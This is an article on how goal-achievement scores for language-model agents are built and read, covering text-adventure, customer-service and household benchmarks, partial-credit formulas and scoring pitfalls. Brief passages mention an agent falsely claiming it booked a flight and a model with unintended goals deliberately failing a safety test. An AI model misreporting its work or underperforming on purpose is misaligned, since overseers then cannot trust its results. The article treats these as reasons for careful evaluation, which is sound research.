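# Goal-Achievement Scores for Language Models in Interactive Multi-Turn Tasks

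## Stated goals, turns and episodes

A goal-achievement score measures how much of an assigned goal a language model achieved in a test that required it to act as well as answer. The tester states the goal in ordinary language, connects the model to an environment that responds to its actions, and lets it work until it stops or reaches the step limit. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (Hartmann and Koller, 2024) covers tests of this kind set in simulated kitchens, Minecraft, websites, phone apps and databases. Other researchers test conversations in much the same way, usually with a second language model playing the person.

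Developers use the scores to compare models. Safety researchers also care whether a high score is a sign that a model pursues goals strongly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system will use unsafe or unethical means towards a long-term goal only if it pursues goals strongly.

A language model by itself only continues text. To act, it needs a second program, called a harness or scaffold, which passes text to the model, extracts the action from its reply, and sends that action to wherever it takes effect. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a test of "an agent" tests the harness and model together, so the score reflects both. The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's version, "systems that independently accomplish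 tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. The two definitions differ in whether they emphasize completing the task or controlling how it is done. For reading test scores, it is enough to define an agent as a model running in a loop.

### The action loop

The harness first sends the model a prompt containing the goal and a description of the starting situation. The model writes an action. The environment, meaning the program, simulated world or conversation partner on the other side, carries the action out if it can and sends back a reply. The harness adds both to the record so far and sends the whole record to the model, which writes its next action. One action together with its reply makes a turn. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, from the first prompt to the stop. (Some authors say "trial" or "rollout" for the episode,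 and "transcript" or "trajectory" for the record of it.)

Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn interaction, put this into notation. Let $q_t$ be what the model receives at turn $t$ and $r_t$ what it writes in response. Before it writes, the history is

$$h_t = (q_1, r_1, q_2, r_2, \dots, q_t)$$

and the model acts as a policy $\pi_\theta(r_t \mid h_t)$, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability in light of that history. The model carries nothing from one turn to the next except this text and any notes or retrieved documents that the harness adds. When the record outgrows the amount of text the model can take in, the harness has to shorten or summarise it, and whatever the summary drops is gone.

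### Fetching a plant

Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025) print a short episode from AdventureGame, their text-only household test, in *Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Table, Book on Shelf*. The full prompt appears in their revised version, *Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Rably, Inat Aphone* (2025). It tells the model that it is playing a text adventure and instructs it to reply with a single action and nothing else, and to write "done" once it has achieved its goal.

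The goal in this episode is to put the potted plant on the table. The opening text puts the model in a living room with a closed cupboard, a table, a chair, and passages to a hallway and a kitchen. There is no plant in sight. The model writes "go hallway", and the reply describes a hallway with a potted plant on the floor. The model takes the plant, and the reply confirms that the plant is in its inventory. The model then goes back to the living room and puts the plant on the table, which the reply also confirms. It writes "done" in the fifth and last turn of the episode.

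A goal state is a checkable condition of the simulated world that must hold when the episode stops, such as the plant being on the table. Most AdventureGame tasks have three goal states, for instance that a pillow, a book and a plate are each in a particular place. The achievement ratio is the number of goal states achieved divided by the number required, so a model that delivers two of the three objects scores two thirds. The stricter all-goals rate is the share of episodes in which every required goal state holds.

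The model could not see the plant from where it started. Researchers call such an environment partially observable because each reply reveals only part of its state, and the model has to infer the rest or go and look. The model's first move was a sensible guess, since the game's rules allow a potted plant to start in the living room, the hallway or the bedroom, but never in the kitchen. Other tests remove the need to guess by showing the model the whole environment. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model a complete text map of a small grid and told it to walk to a marked square. They showed the whole map because even leading models kept doubling back on partly hidden grids, and it was hard to tell whether a model lacked the skill to search or had the skill but was not using it to pursue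 the goal.

Episodes also differ in how they end. In AdventureGame, the model must declare itself finished. If it breaks the reply format or reaches fifty turns, the program ends the episode and records it as aborted. Most environments in Hartmann and Koller's survey likewise require a dedicated final action, but some stop automatically when the model reaches a goal state. Automatic stopping makes a task easier because the model does not have to detect that it has reached the goal.

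The prompt can make a task easier too. *From Word to World* (2025) reproduces a prompt for ALFWorld, another household test. Under this prompt, the model receives a list of permitted actions at every turn and is told in advance that the reply "Nothing happened" means an action was invalid. AdventureGame provides no such list, so the model has to find out from the replies what the program will accept. A gap between two household scores may therefore come partly from only one model having been given a list.

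### Interactive tasks and fixed transcripts

If the model had gone to the kitchen first, its next input would have described a kitchen. This dependence is what makes a task interactive. Li and colleagues write it as

$$q_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid h_t, r_t)$$

which means that the next input depends on the history and on what the model has just done. In a fixed multi-turn test it does not, because the tester has written the inputs in advance. Li and colleagues put most of the MT-Bench family here. The original MT-Bench is a set of eighty two-turn dialogues in which the second question stays the same whatever the model answered to the first. A fixed version of the plant episode might show the model three turns, already written, and ask for the fourth. A model that would never have found the plant would then start in the living room with the plant in its inventory.

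Fixed tests are cheaper and easier to repeat. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much they distort results for conversations, using a simulated user, a language model that plays the human partner and reacts to what the tested model writes. On 200 matched cases, the pass rate was 36.5% with the reacting user, 35.0% when the tested models received a recording of the user's messages from an earlier run, and 32.5% when they received a ready-made conversation and wrote only the last reply.

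Those averages are close, but individual verdicts changed a great deal. Chen and colleagues took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, and gave the failing model the user messages recorded with the passing one. This turned the failure into a pass in 45.8% of cases, and giving it the passing model's entire conversation up to the last reply did so in 62.5%. Transfers in the opposite direction turned passes into failures at similar rates, 54.2% and 60.4%, whereas replaying a model's own earlier conversation changed the verdict in at most 3.6% of cases. Because the two models already disagreed on every scenario chosen, these rates don't measure how often a typical verdict would flip. They are still strong evidence that a recorded conversation carries some of the performance of the model that first took part in it, so a fixed test can credit one model with another's work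 even when its average is about right.

Researchers can also freeze part of a conversation deliberately, as an experiment. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) compares giving a model its full instruction in one message with having a simulated user reveal the same instruction in pieces. It then replays the finished piecemeal conversations with the user's messages unchanged and the model's earlier replies altered, to test whether those replies affected the final result. Because the user can no longer adapt, the measured effect leaves out anything a real user would have said differently in response to the altered replies.

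### Three things called "the goal"

When someone writes that a model "achieved its goal", they may mean the goal stated in the prompt, one a user has in mind, or one the model acquired in training.

The stated goal is the outcome the prompt tells the model to bring about. It can describe the goal states the tester checks more or less directly. Hartmann and Koller contrast an instruction to put a green triangle west of a red circle, which nearly describes the finished state, with a request to play a Spotify playlist long enough for today's workout. For the playlist, the model first has to find out what would count as success. Some tests state no goal. In *TALES* (2025), a collection of text-adventure games, the player only sometimes receives an explicit goal, and most of the games award points for progress. These points show how far a model got in a game, but when no goal was stated, they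 are weak evidence of how well it follows one.

Users reveal their goals gradually and may change them during a conversation. In *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) count adapting to such changes as part of completing a task. In one TurnFlow scenario, a simulated beginner first asks for an inventory tracker in Excel. Over several turns, the user adds barcode scanning, links to a payment system, live synchronisation between several shops and demand forecasting, then asks for a timeline to build all of it within a couple of months. The requests now add up to a large software project, so the model must reject the timeline to pass, and it fails if it supplies the schedule the user asked for.

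I would not call this a direct measurement of what a user wants, because the "user" follows a specification that a language model drafted under the researchers' rules. Chen and colleagues describe their pass criteria as authored conversational policies. Such criteria can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that in a flight-booking test, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did, but the test marked this as a failure.

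A model may also have acquired goals in training, but it is hard to establish from its behaviour whether it has any and what they are. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with unintended goals could behave well, or fail a safety test on purpose, whenever doing so served those goals. Their grid experiments include a milder case of behaviour that the stated goal does not explain. In one variant, they left a key on the map with no door for it to open. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B still reached the target square in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. This is weak evidence for an acquired goal, since keys are useful in most games and a learned habit would explain the detours just as well. Still, the success rate alone gives almost no indication of these detours.

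Goal-achievement scores measure success at either the stated goal or the user's goal. The scorer compares what happened with criteria set beforehand. It may be a program that inspects the final state, or a language model (a "model judge") that reads the transcript and decides whether the goal was reached. Nobody has such criteria for a goal that a model may have acquired in training, so the scores don't measure success at that kind of goal.

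### Outcomes and pursuit

"Pursuing a goal" describes how and why an outcome came about. A score records only the outcome, so how much can we infer from it about the pursuit?

One reason to score outcomes is that an agent may falsely report success. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends a conversation by saying that it has booked a flight. The agent has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database, and checking the database catches a false claim that a reader of the conversation might believe.

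The same check measures almost nothing besides the final state. In the plant episode, a model that reasoned about where plants usually stand would get full marks, and so would one that picked up every object in the house and tried each one on every surface. A model that left the task for twenty turns to tidy the kitchen and then came back to it would also get full marks, although it had moved away from the stated goal, which researchers call "goal drift". If the plant had been on the table from the start, a model that immediately wrote "done" would have scored the same. In an environment that restricts which methods are permitted, a check of the final state alone would not show that a model had broken the rules.

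Low scores are also hard to interpret. A model that searches room after room and finds the plant on its fiftieth turn has achieved no goal state, the same as a model that never left the living room. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do when a skill is tested by itself, from its goal-directedness, which is its "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". By their definition, a model can fail a task and still be fully goal-directed if it did as well as its abilities allowed.

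## How a test with machine-checked goals is built

Before a program can check whether a model reached a goal, the test's designers have to turn the goal into conditions the program can look up. They also have to decide when the program checks those conditions, and what happens to a model that runs out of turns or replies in the wrong form. AdventureGame, the household test with the potted plant, is small enough to show all these decisions. Jordan and colleagues built it on clembench, a framework for testing language models by having them play games. According to *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (2025), running a clembench evaluation usually takes a single command.

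### A house stored as facts

AdventureGame stores the house as a set of short facts. Some can change during play, such as where an object is or whether a cupboard is open. Others never change and record each object's type, for example that a player can carry a book or put things on a table. The standard house draws on six kinds of room and 22 kinds of object, including furniture.

Each command goes through two checks. The program first parses it, which means testing whether the words fit the game's grammar. It then compares the conditions for that action with the stored facts. If they hold, the program deletes the facts that are no longer true and adds the new ones. When the player puts the plant on the table, the set of facts $s_t$ becomes

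$$s_{t+1} = \big(s_t \setminus \{\text{in(plant, inventory)}\}\big) \cup \{\text{on(plant, table)}\}$$

If either check fails, the house doesn't change and the model receives an error message, such as "You can't go to a hallway from here."

The environment builds every reply from a template, so the same command in the same situation always gets the same reply. Jordan and colleagues also set each model's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its choice of words. If two models get different scores on the same task, the difference comes from their commands, not from luck in the environment.

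The grammar has seven ordinary commands (go, take, put, open, close, examine and look) plus "done". The prompt shows only "open cupboard", as an example of the format. Models usually produce the other commands without being shown them, because text adventures have used them for decades, but they get some of the rules wrong. A player can walk only to an adjoining room, and every model that Jordan and colleagues tested sometimes tried to go straight to a room further away. The better models stopped doing this after a reply that it was impossible, while the weaker ones repeated the mistake within the same episode.

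### When the program looks

The model must begin each reply with a greater-than sign, followed by its command. A single reply in any other form aborts the game. The limit of fifty turns is more than most tasks need. In an example from Jordan and colleagues, delivering three objects takes thirteen turns.

The program tracks goal states throughout the episode but scores only those that hold after the last turn. A model that puts the book on the right shelf and later removes it gets no credit for that goal. A model loses no credit for mistakes it repairs. In one episode, OpenAI's o3-mini left a pillow on a side table when the goal was a different table, then found the right table and worked out a nine-step plan that included going back for the pillow.

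The program also records which facts the model has seen by each turn. Jordan and colleagues use this record to distinguish actions that gather information, such as examining an object, from actions that bring the goal closer. The main scores do not use this record.

### What each variant isolates

Jordan and colleagues vary the standard three-object delivery across nine experiments with 16 instances each, so a full run has 144 episodes.

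| Experiments | What changes | What the change is meant to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (easy, hard) | Easy: the objects are in plain view, near where they must go. Hard: they start in closed containers, further away, and each has its own destination | Searching, and keeping to a goal over more steps |
| Inventory limit (easy, hard) | The player can carry only two objects at a time | Planning around a limited resource |
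| Pre-exploration (easy, hard) | The record opens with six to eight moves through the house, already made | Delivering objects without first having to explore |
| Invented words, easy | Made-up words replace three nouns and one verb, and the prompt explains the verb | Using a new word after an explanation |
| Invented words, medium | Made-up words replace nine nouns and three verbs, and the prompt lists the verbs without explaining them | Learning meanings from the replies |
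| Invented words, hard | Made-up words replace all names of rooms and objects, all adjectives for their states and the verbs that change those states | Learning almost the whole vocabulary from the replies |

The invented words are meant to keep a model from relying on what it already knows. It can solve much of the standard task using facts from its training text, such as that plates are kept in kitchens and food is in the refrigerator, which has to be opened, but that text contains nothing about a "stord". In one easy instance, "stord" means shelf, "decte" means book and "aphon" means put, so the model has to write "aphon decte on stord". In the medium version, it has to try the listed verbs on things and work out from the replies what each one does.

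The hard version also changes the task. Instead of delivering things, the player has to change the states of objects, for instance by using "mator" on a "subst" so that it becomes "dent". Some objects have three possible states and need two actions in the right order. But the house is simpler, with only four rooms in a line and nothing hidden, so the three levels do not form a single scale of difficulty. o3-mini solved 43.7% of the medium instances and 87.5% of the hard ones. Jordan and colleagues attribute such reversals to the simpler house.

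Pre-exploration has a similar problem. o3-mini scored 75.0% on the hard tasks with it and 87.5% without it, although pre-exploration should make a task easier by giving the model the layout and the locations of objects or their containers. Jordan and colleagues suspect that the model imitates the ready-made moves, which show a player walking past useful objects without picking them up. That is plausible, but with 16 instances per experiment, the drop amounts to two episodes, which is far too few to tell imitation from chance.

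### The shortest solution and a human player

Each action's definition includes a version for Clingo, a logic solver that Jordan and colleagues use to find the shortest solution to every instance. The shortest solution to the plant episode takes five turns, including "done", and the model also took five. If it had tried the kitchen first, it would have had to come back through the living room, taking seven turns but getting the same score.

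The solver works from the stored facts, so it never has to search. Its optimum is a lower bound on the number of turns, and even a perfect player who starts without knowing where things are will often need more. Jordan and colleagues plot average turn counts against this bound. The strongest models came closer to it when they had the pre-exploration moves. With invented words, every model took clearly more turns than the optimum, as expected when a player has to use turns to learn what the verbs mean.

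For a human baseline, one annotator with a background in computational linguistics played the first five instances of each experiment, 45 episodes in all, and achieved every goal state in each episode. This shows that a person can solve those instances from the same text, but it is weak evidence about people in general. The 45 episodes were also easier than the full set of 144, since all ten models did better on them. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an all-goals rate of 97.8% on the 45 episodes and 88.2% on the full set.

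The 97.8% figure depends on correcting the published table, which appears to have two column headings swapped. As printed, Claude achieved all goals in 100% of episodes but had an average achievement ratio of 99.3%, which is impossible because achieving every goal in every episode would make the ratio 100%. Exchanging the headings makes the figures consistent: Claude succeeded in 44 of 45 episodes and missed one of 135 goal states.

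### Comparing a whole database with a target

AdventureGame checks only the facts that the goal mentions. A model could leave every cupboard open and the sandwich on the bed and still get full marks. Tests that imitate business software often check more. The best-known family is τ-bench, in which the model plays a customer-service agent. Sierra, a company that builds such agents, launched the original in June 2024 and its current successor, τ³-bench, in March 2026.

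The agent has a written company policy, a set of tools for reading and changing a database, and a simulated user with a request. In the retail part, the database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. When the episode is over, a program compares the database with the state it ought to be in. Let $G$ be the set of goal states, $s_T$ the final state and $s^*$ the target. AdventureGame and τ-bench then apply different tests:

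$$G \subseteq s_T \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_T = s^*$$

The test on the left passes if the final facts include all the required ones. The test on the right passes only if the final state matches the target exactly, so an agent that processes the right return but also changes the customer's address fails. AppWorld, a test with 750 tasks in nine simulated apps, separates these two requirements. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes its checks as covering both whether the agent completed the task and whether it changed anything it should not have.

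An exact match also gives no partial credit, so an agent that makes nine of ten required updates scores the same as one that makes none. But the agent can make the changes in any order that leads to the same final database.

Some of what matters in customer service isn't recorded in a database, so τ-bench separately checks whether the agent gave the user the information the task required. Refusals are harder to check. If the policy forbids what the user wants and nothing else needs updating, the target database is identical to the starting one, so an agent that does nothing also matches it.

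In *τ²-Bench*, the version between the original and the current one, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) added a telecom part that works more like AdventureGame. They built each problem from three kinds of function: one that breaks something, one that repairs it and one that tests the result. For example, the first switches a phone to airplane mode, the second switches it back and the third checks that the phone has service. They combined these functions into 2,285 tasks and selected 114. Their program confirmed for each task that the repairs satisfied the tests and that the problem persisted until all of the repairs had run, so no agent can pass by doing nothing. However, telecom tasks use only these tests to decide success, so a needless change that no test covers goes undetected.

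τ³-bench added a banking part with 97 tasks, bringing the total to 375 in four domains by Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench*. Success again depends on the database. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* contrasts this with judging how polished or convincing the conversation sounds. For most of the banking tasks, the scoring program produces the target by replaying a list of required actions, so the target is only as good as the list. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, had two reviewers who had not written the tasks check every target and work through at least one valid solution by hand. After running the models, they also searched the transcripts for shortcuts. Such care is warranted: *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks.

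Like AdventureGame, the banking part hides most of its actions, but an agent finds them by reading instead of guessing. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the bank's 698 internal documents, and the agent can't use one until it has found the page that names it. An agent that never finds the page for disputing a charge can't open the dispute, so it fails the database check.

To see how much of the difficulty lay in searching, Shi and colleagues gave models the relevant documents at the start. The best result rose from 25.5%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 without the documents, to 39.7%, by Claude Opus 4.5 with them. Even then, Claude Opus 4.5 failed about three in five tasks, so searching can't be the only obstacle. A typical task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls, and one wrong update is enough to fail it.

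### Which failures count as missing the goal

On AdventureGame's medium invented-word tasks, o3-mini and OpenAI's GPT-4o both succeeded in 7 of 16 episodes, an all-goals rate of 43.7%, but they failed in different ways. All nine of o3-mini's failures were aborted episodes. Three of GPT-4o's failures were also aborted, and in the other six it wrote "done" while at least one goal state was missing.

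#### Reply format

An episode can be aborted for reasons that have little to do with the goal. In the first round of AdventureGame experiments, the most common cause of aborts for o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the two best models, was a reply without the required greater-than sign. Some models dropped the format to explain themselves, as they would to a person; one replied that it did not know how to interpret the "look" action. Jordan and colleagues needed a separate category for replies that contained the finishing word but lacked the sign. A model that gives such a reply may have put every object in place, but it still fails the episode.

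A more lenient program could ignore the missing sign. The score would then depend less on following instructions and more on delivering objects. Neither version is wrong, but a reader who treats the strict score as a measure of household problem-solving will underrate a model that solves the problems but omits the punctuation.

#### The stop command

A model that delivers all three objects but keeps moving until turn fifty without writing "done" fails, even though every goal state holds. Jordan and colleagues concluded that episodes were aborted mainly because models did not recognise that they had finished. Their evidence is incomplete, since a model that reaches turn fifty may still be looking for the third object. Checking which goal states hold at turn fifty would distinguish the two cases.

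The achievement ratio gives such a model partial credit, because it still counts the goal states that hold when the program aborts an episode. The published averages imply that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model from Alibaba, received some of this credit. It achieved all goals in 25.0% of episodes and stopped too early in another 22.9%. With three goal states per task, an episode that the model stops too early can score at most two thirds, so these two groups together could bring the average ratio to about 40% at most. The reported ratio is 47.8%, so the rest must come from aborted episodes.

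#### Feedback wording

AdventureGame's error messages identify the obstacle, so a model that tries to walk through a wall learns a rule it can use for the rest of the episode. From the reply "Nothing happened" in the ALFWorld prompt, a model can learn only that something was wrong. When a task uses invented words, the model can learn their meanings only from the replies. In one episode, o3-mini tried unknown verbs and could learn from the replies that "aling" means take and "vater" means open. Vaguer replies would make the same tasks much harder without changing any goal state.

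The goal's wording matters for the same reason. The program treats a table and a side table as different objects. Most of the models at some point failed to find the table and left everything on the side table. They received no credit for this, though a person who had asked for help tidying up might have been satisfied.

#### Turn limits

Testers often choose their own limit on an episode's length. For τ²-bench, the testing library MASEval allows 200 steps by default and lists this as the original code's setting. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training methods, allowed 300. The public leaderboard result for GPT-5 came from runs limited to 100 messages, whereas Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a separate implementation of the test, ran the same model with no limit.

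| GPT-5 success rate | No limit, one attempt per task | 100 messages, four attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 82.5% | 81.6% |
| Airline | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Telecom | 93.9% | 95.8% |

Each difference is smaller than the standard error of the run without a limit, so these results don't suggest that GPT-5 needed more than 100 messages, though a slower model might. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the limit, because the two implementations seem to score slightly differently. Barres and colleagues score telecom tasks only on the final state, while Inspect Evals, according to its description, also requires correct tool calls. For airline tasks, Inspect Evals uses a language model to grade some of the goals, so part of a supposedly machine-checked score depends on a model's judgement.

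## What the achievement ratio measures and what it leaves out

When an episode of a machine-checked test ends, the program knows which goal states hold, and the tester has to turn that list into a number. With $G$ for the required goal states and $s_T$ for the final state, as before, the achievement ratio for one episode is

$$R = \frac{|G \cap s_T|}{|G|}$$

where the bars mean "the number of items in". The stricter rule gives the episode 1 if $R = 1$ and 0 otherwise. Averaging the first score over all episodes gives the mean ratio $\bar R$, and averaging the second gives the all-goals rate $q$. (Both averages here give every episode the same weight, which is only one of several possible rules.)

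When a task has a single goal state, like the plant on the table, the two scores always agree.

### Forerunners

Researchers gave partial credit for household tasks before language models could attempt them. Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ALFRED*, tested agents that see a simulated home through a camera and follow written instructions. In a pure navigation test, a tester can only measure how far from the target the agent stopped. A household task also has conditions that a program can check one by one. Shridhar and colleagues called the share of these conditions that hold at the end "goal-condition success", which is the same measure as the achievement ratio.

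For example, the instruction to put a hot potato slice on the counter has four conditions: a potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the hot slice is the one on the counter. An agent that cuts the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter scores 2/4.

Partial credit was useful because agents almost never completed a whole task. The main baseline agent completed 0.5% of tasks in homes that were not in its training data, but met 7.1% of goal conditions. Human players completed 91.0% and met 94.5%. *Mastering PokeGym* (2026) still reports the measure for 255 ALFRED tasks, along with a version that penalises long routes. In the original form of that penalty, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the expert demonstration gets half the credit.

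*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives language models partial credit on nine kinds of task, including text games, websites and spreadsheets. Its "progress rate" differs from ALFRED's measure in two ways. For many tasks, it counts steps on the way to the goal as well as conditions of the finished state. To put a clean egg in the microwave, for example, the steps are opening the fridge, taking the egg, cleaning it and putting it in the microwave. The progress rate also records the best point the model reached during the episode, even if the model later undid some of that progress.

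Ma and colleagues argue that the progress rate distinguishes models with similar success rates. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b, two small models of the time, completed 2.1% and 3.9% of tasks, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. Four members of the research team also rated 60 transcripts for each of eight tasks without seeing the automatic score, and their ratings correlated with it at above 0.95 on every task. Because the raters helped write the paper, this is good evidence that the program applies the team's idea of progress, but weaker evidence that anyone else shares that idea.

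### One name for different quantities

The names of these measures are easy to confuse. Jordan and colleagues call AdventureGame's achievement ratio the "Goal Success Rate". *Socratic Planner* (2024), a paper on planning for household robots, uses "Goal Conditioned success rate" for ALFRED's partial-credit measure and "Success Rate" for the all-or-nothing one. Arghal and colleagues use "success rate" in their grid experiments for the share of runs that end on the target square, with no partial credit.

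OpenAI's GPT-4o had a Goal Success Rate of 75.9% in AdventureGame, but the share of tasks it completed was almost 20 points lower. Before comparing two such percentages, it helps to check how much credit each test gives for achieving two goals out of three.

### Separating successes from partial credit

A mean ratio mixes complete successes with partial credit from failures, but anyone who also has the all-goals rate can separate them. Let $r$ be the mean ratio in the episodes that did not succeed. Out of $N$ episodes, $qN$ succeed and contribute 1 each. The other $(1-q)N$ contribute $r$ on average. So

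$$\bar R = \frac{qN \cdot 1 + (1-q)N \cdot r}{N} = q + (1-q)\,r$$

and therefore

$$r = \frac{\bar R - q}{1 - q}$$

For GPT-4o in AdventureGame, $r = (0.759 - 0.562)/(1 - 0.562)$, or about 0.45. The table gives the same calculation for three other models that Jordan and colleagues tested.

| Model | All-goals rate $q$ | Mean ratio $\bar R$ | Ratio in failed episodes $r$ | Aborted episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
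| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.2% | 90.5% | 0.19 | 2.1% |
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 85.9% | 0.32 | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 75.9% | 0.45 | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 35.7% | 0.19 | 60.1% |

The best and the worst of the ten models have the same $r$, so $r$ doesn't measure a model's quality.

In counts, Claude failed 17 of its 144 episodes and GPT-4o failed 63. If every task had three goal states, as most do, Claude achieved about 10 of the 51 goal states in its failed episodes, and GPT-4o about 85 of 189. It looks as if Claude rarely failed but achieved few goal states when it did.

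The results for the separate experiments suggest a more mundane explanation. Eleven of Claude's 17 failures came in the three easy delivery experiments, and in all eleven it wrote "done" itself. In the easy task that Jordan and colleagues print, all three objects go to the same table, so a model that mistakes the side table for the table, as most of the models did at some point, misses all three goal states with one error. GPT-4o had 30 of its 63 failures in the hard delivery experiments, where each object has its own destination and a model that picks one wrong piece of furniture misses one goal state. If this is right, Claude's low $r$ comes largely from episodes in which it found and carried everything but put it all in the wrong place. This is a conjecture from the totals, and confirming it would require checking the individual episodes.

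Llama-3.1-8B probably reached 0.19 by another route. The program aborted 60.1% of its episodes, many of them presumably before it had delivered much.

An average also doesn't show how partial credit is spread across episodes. GPT-4o would have an $r$ of about 0.44 if it had delivered two objects in two thirds of its failed episodes and none in the rest, or if it had delivered one object in two thirds of them and two in the rest. The first pattern might point to occasional total breakdowns, and the second to a model that regularly stops early.

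Scoring details also affect $r$. An AdventureGame episode that hit the turn limit with every object in place counts as a failure with a ratio of 1, so some of $r$ may come from episodes in which the model finished its deliveries. And if a failed episode must miss at least one goal state, $r$ can't exceed 2/3 when there are three but can reach 0.9 when there are ten. Comparing $r$ across different tests is therefore mostly meaningless.

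### Goal states that hold from the start

If the book is already on the shelf when a three-object task begins, a model that immediately writes "done" gets a third of the credit.

Ma and colleagues give an example with toy blocks. The goal is that block a is on block b and block b is on the table. With both blocks on the table, half of the goal holds, so the matching score is 0.5. If the blocks started this way, a model would score 0.5 before it moved anything. Ma and colleagues say that progress starts at zero, but their formula takes the best score over all states, including the first, so taken literally, it counts that initial 0.5 as progress.

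The remedy is to measure from the starting ratio. Let $R_0$ be the ratio before the model's first action and $R_T$ the ratio at the end. The corrected score is

$$R' = \frac{R_T - R_0}{1 - R_0}$$

With the correction, a model that does nothing gets 0 and a model that finishes the task still gets 1. If one of three goal states is true at the start, a model that achieves one more raises the uncorrected ratio from 1/3 to 2/3 and gets a corrected score of 1/2.

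A simpler fix is to leave out the goal states that already held at the start. This gives the same result unless the model disturbs one of them. Suppose it delivers the pillow but knocks the book off the shelf. The simpler version gives it 1/2, because the book no longer counts, while the corrected score is 0, because the room is no nearer to the goal. The correction therefore seems better to me, and it can go below zero when a model undoes more goal states than it achieves. The corrected score is undefined when every goal state holds at the start, because the denominator is zero, and a benchmark that includes such tasks rewards models for doing nothing.

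Neither fix removes credit for things an agent would have done without a goal. Shridhar and colleagues trained one version of their ALFRED agent without any instructions. In unfamiliar homes, it met 6.6% of goal conditions by handling objects it knew from training, while the version with instructions met 7.1%. An agent that acted at random scored zero, so the credit came from learned habits and hardly depended on the stated goal. Instructions made more difference in familiar homes, where the agent met 7.4% of goal conditions with them and 5.0% without.

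These networks were small and far weaker than today's language models, but the control would work just as well now. It involves running the same model in the same environment without the goal and measuring how much partial credit it collects. That baseline matters more than the starting position when interpreting a ratio as a sign that the model is pursuing the goal.

### Goal states that depend on each other

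The ratio counts each goal state as a separate achievement, but often one can't hold without another. In the potato task, the fourth condition requires the other three. An agent that heats one slice and puts a different, cold slice on the counter therefore gets 3/4, even though there is no hot potato on the counter.

In a whole episode, failing an early step also keeps an agent from showing whether it can do the later ones. An agent that can't find a knife gets no credit, however well it can use a microwave. To test steps separately, Shridhar and colleagues replayed the expert's actions up to a chosen step and then let the agent attempt only that step. In unfamiliar homes, one version of the agent scored 89% for heating an object, 22% for walking to the right place and 12% for slicing, including the penalty for long routes.

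Test designers can give credit for preparatory steps, but then the score depends on which steps they list. In AdventureGame, a model that reaches the living room with the plant in its inventory has not yet achieved any goals. In AgentBoard, a model standing in the kitchen holding the egg has completed two of four steps, for a progress rate of 50%.

A listed step may also be unnecessary. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science, some tasks let a player vaporise a liquid with either a stove or a blast furnace. A program that gave credit for using the stove would underrate a player who chose the furnace. Ma and colleagues avoided this by rewriting the goal to specify the stove, which made the score more accurate but removed a choice the model would have had in the original game. They made changes of this kind to 36 ScienceWorld tasks, which was 40% of the ScienceWorld tasks they used,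 but to fewer than 5% of tasks overall.

The grid experiments of Arghal and colleagues show how a step can become unnecessary when the task changes. In one variant, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the target square, and it collected the key and reached the square every time. In the variant with no door, it still sometimes picked up the key. A tester who left "has the key" as a subgoal in that variant would have given the model credit for a detour.

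### Final and peak completion

A model can achieve a goal state and then undo it. AdventureGame and ALFRED score the state at the end of the episode, while AgentBoard scores the best state reached during it. A tester could also count every goal state that held at any time. Suppose a model puts the book and the plate in their places, takes both away again, and then delivers the pillow. It scores 1/3 for the final state, 2/3 for the best state, and 3/3 if every goal state it ever achieved counts.

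Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorBench*, report both final and peak completion. Their test puts a model in control of a simulated hand, with a mark somewhere on the simulated body and a mirror in front of it. The model moves the hand one step at a time until it is close enough to the mark or the steps run out. If $d_0$ is the starting distance, $d_T$ the final distance and $d_{\text{th}}$ the distance that counts as touching, then

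$$\text{final} = 1 - \frac{d_T - d_{\text{th}}}{d_0 - d_{\text{th}}} \qquad \text{peak} = 1 - \frac{\min_i d_i - d_{\text{th}}}{d_0 - d_{\text{th}}}$$

This corrects for the starting position in the same way as above, but uses distance instead of goal states. A hand that stays where it is scores 0, and one that ends further from the goal than it started scores below 0.

| Agent | Success rate | Final completion | Peak completion |
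|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | −0.197 | 0.451 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.5% | 0.389 | 0.630 |
| Random moves | 1.5% | −0.087 | 0.274 |

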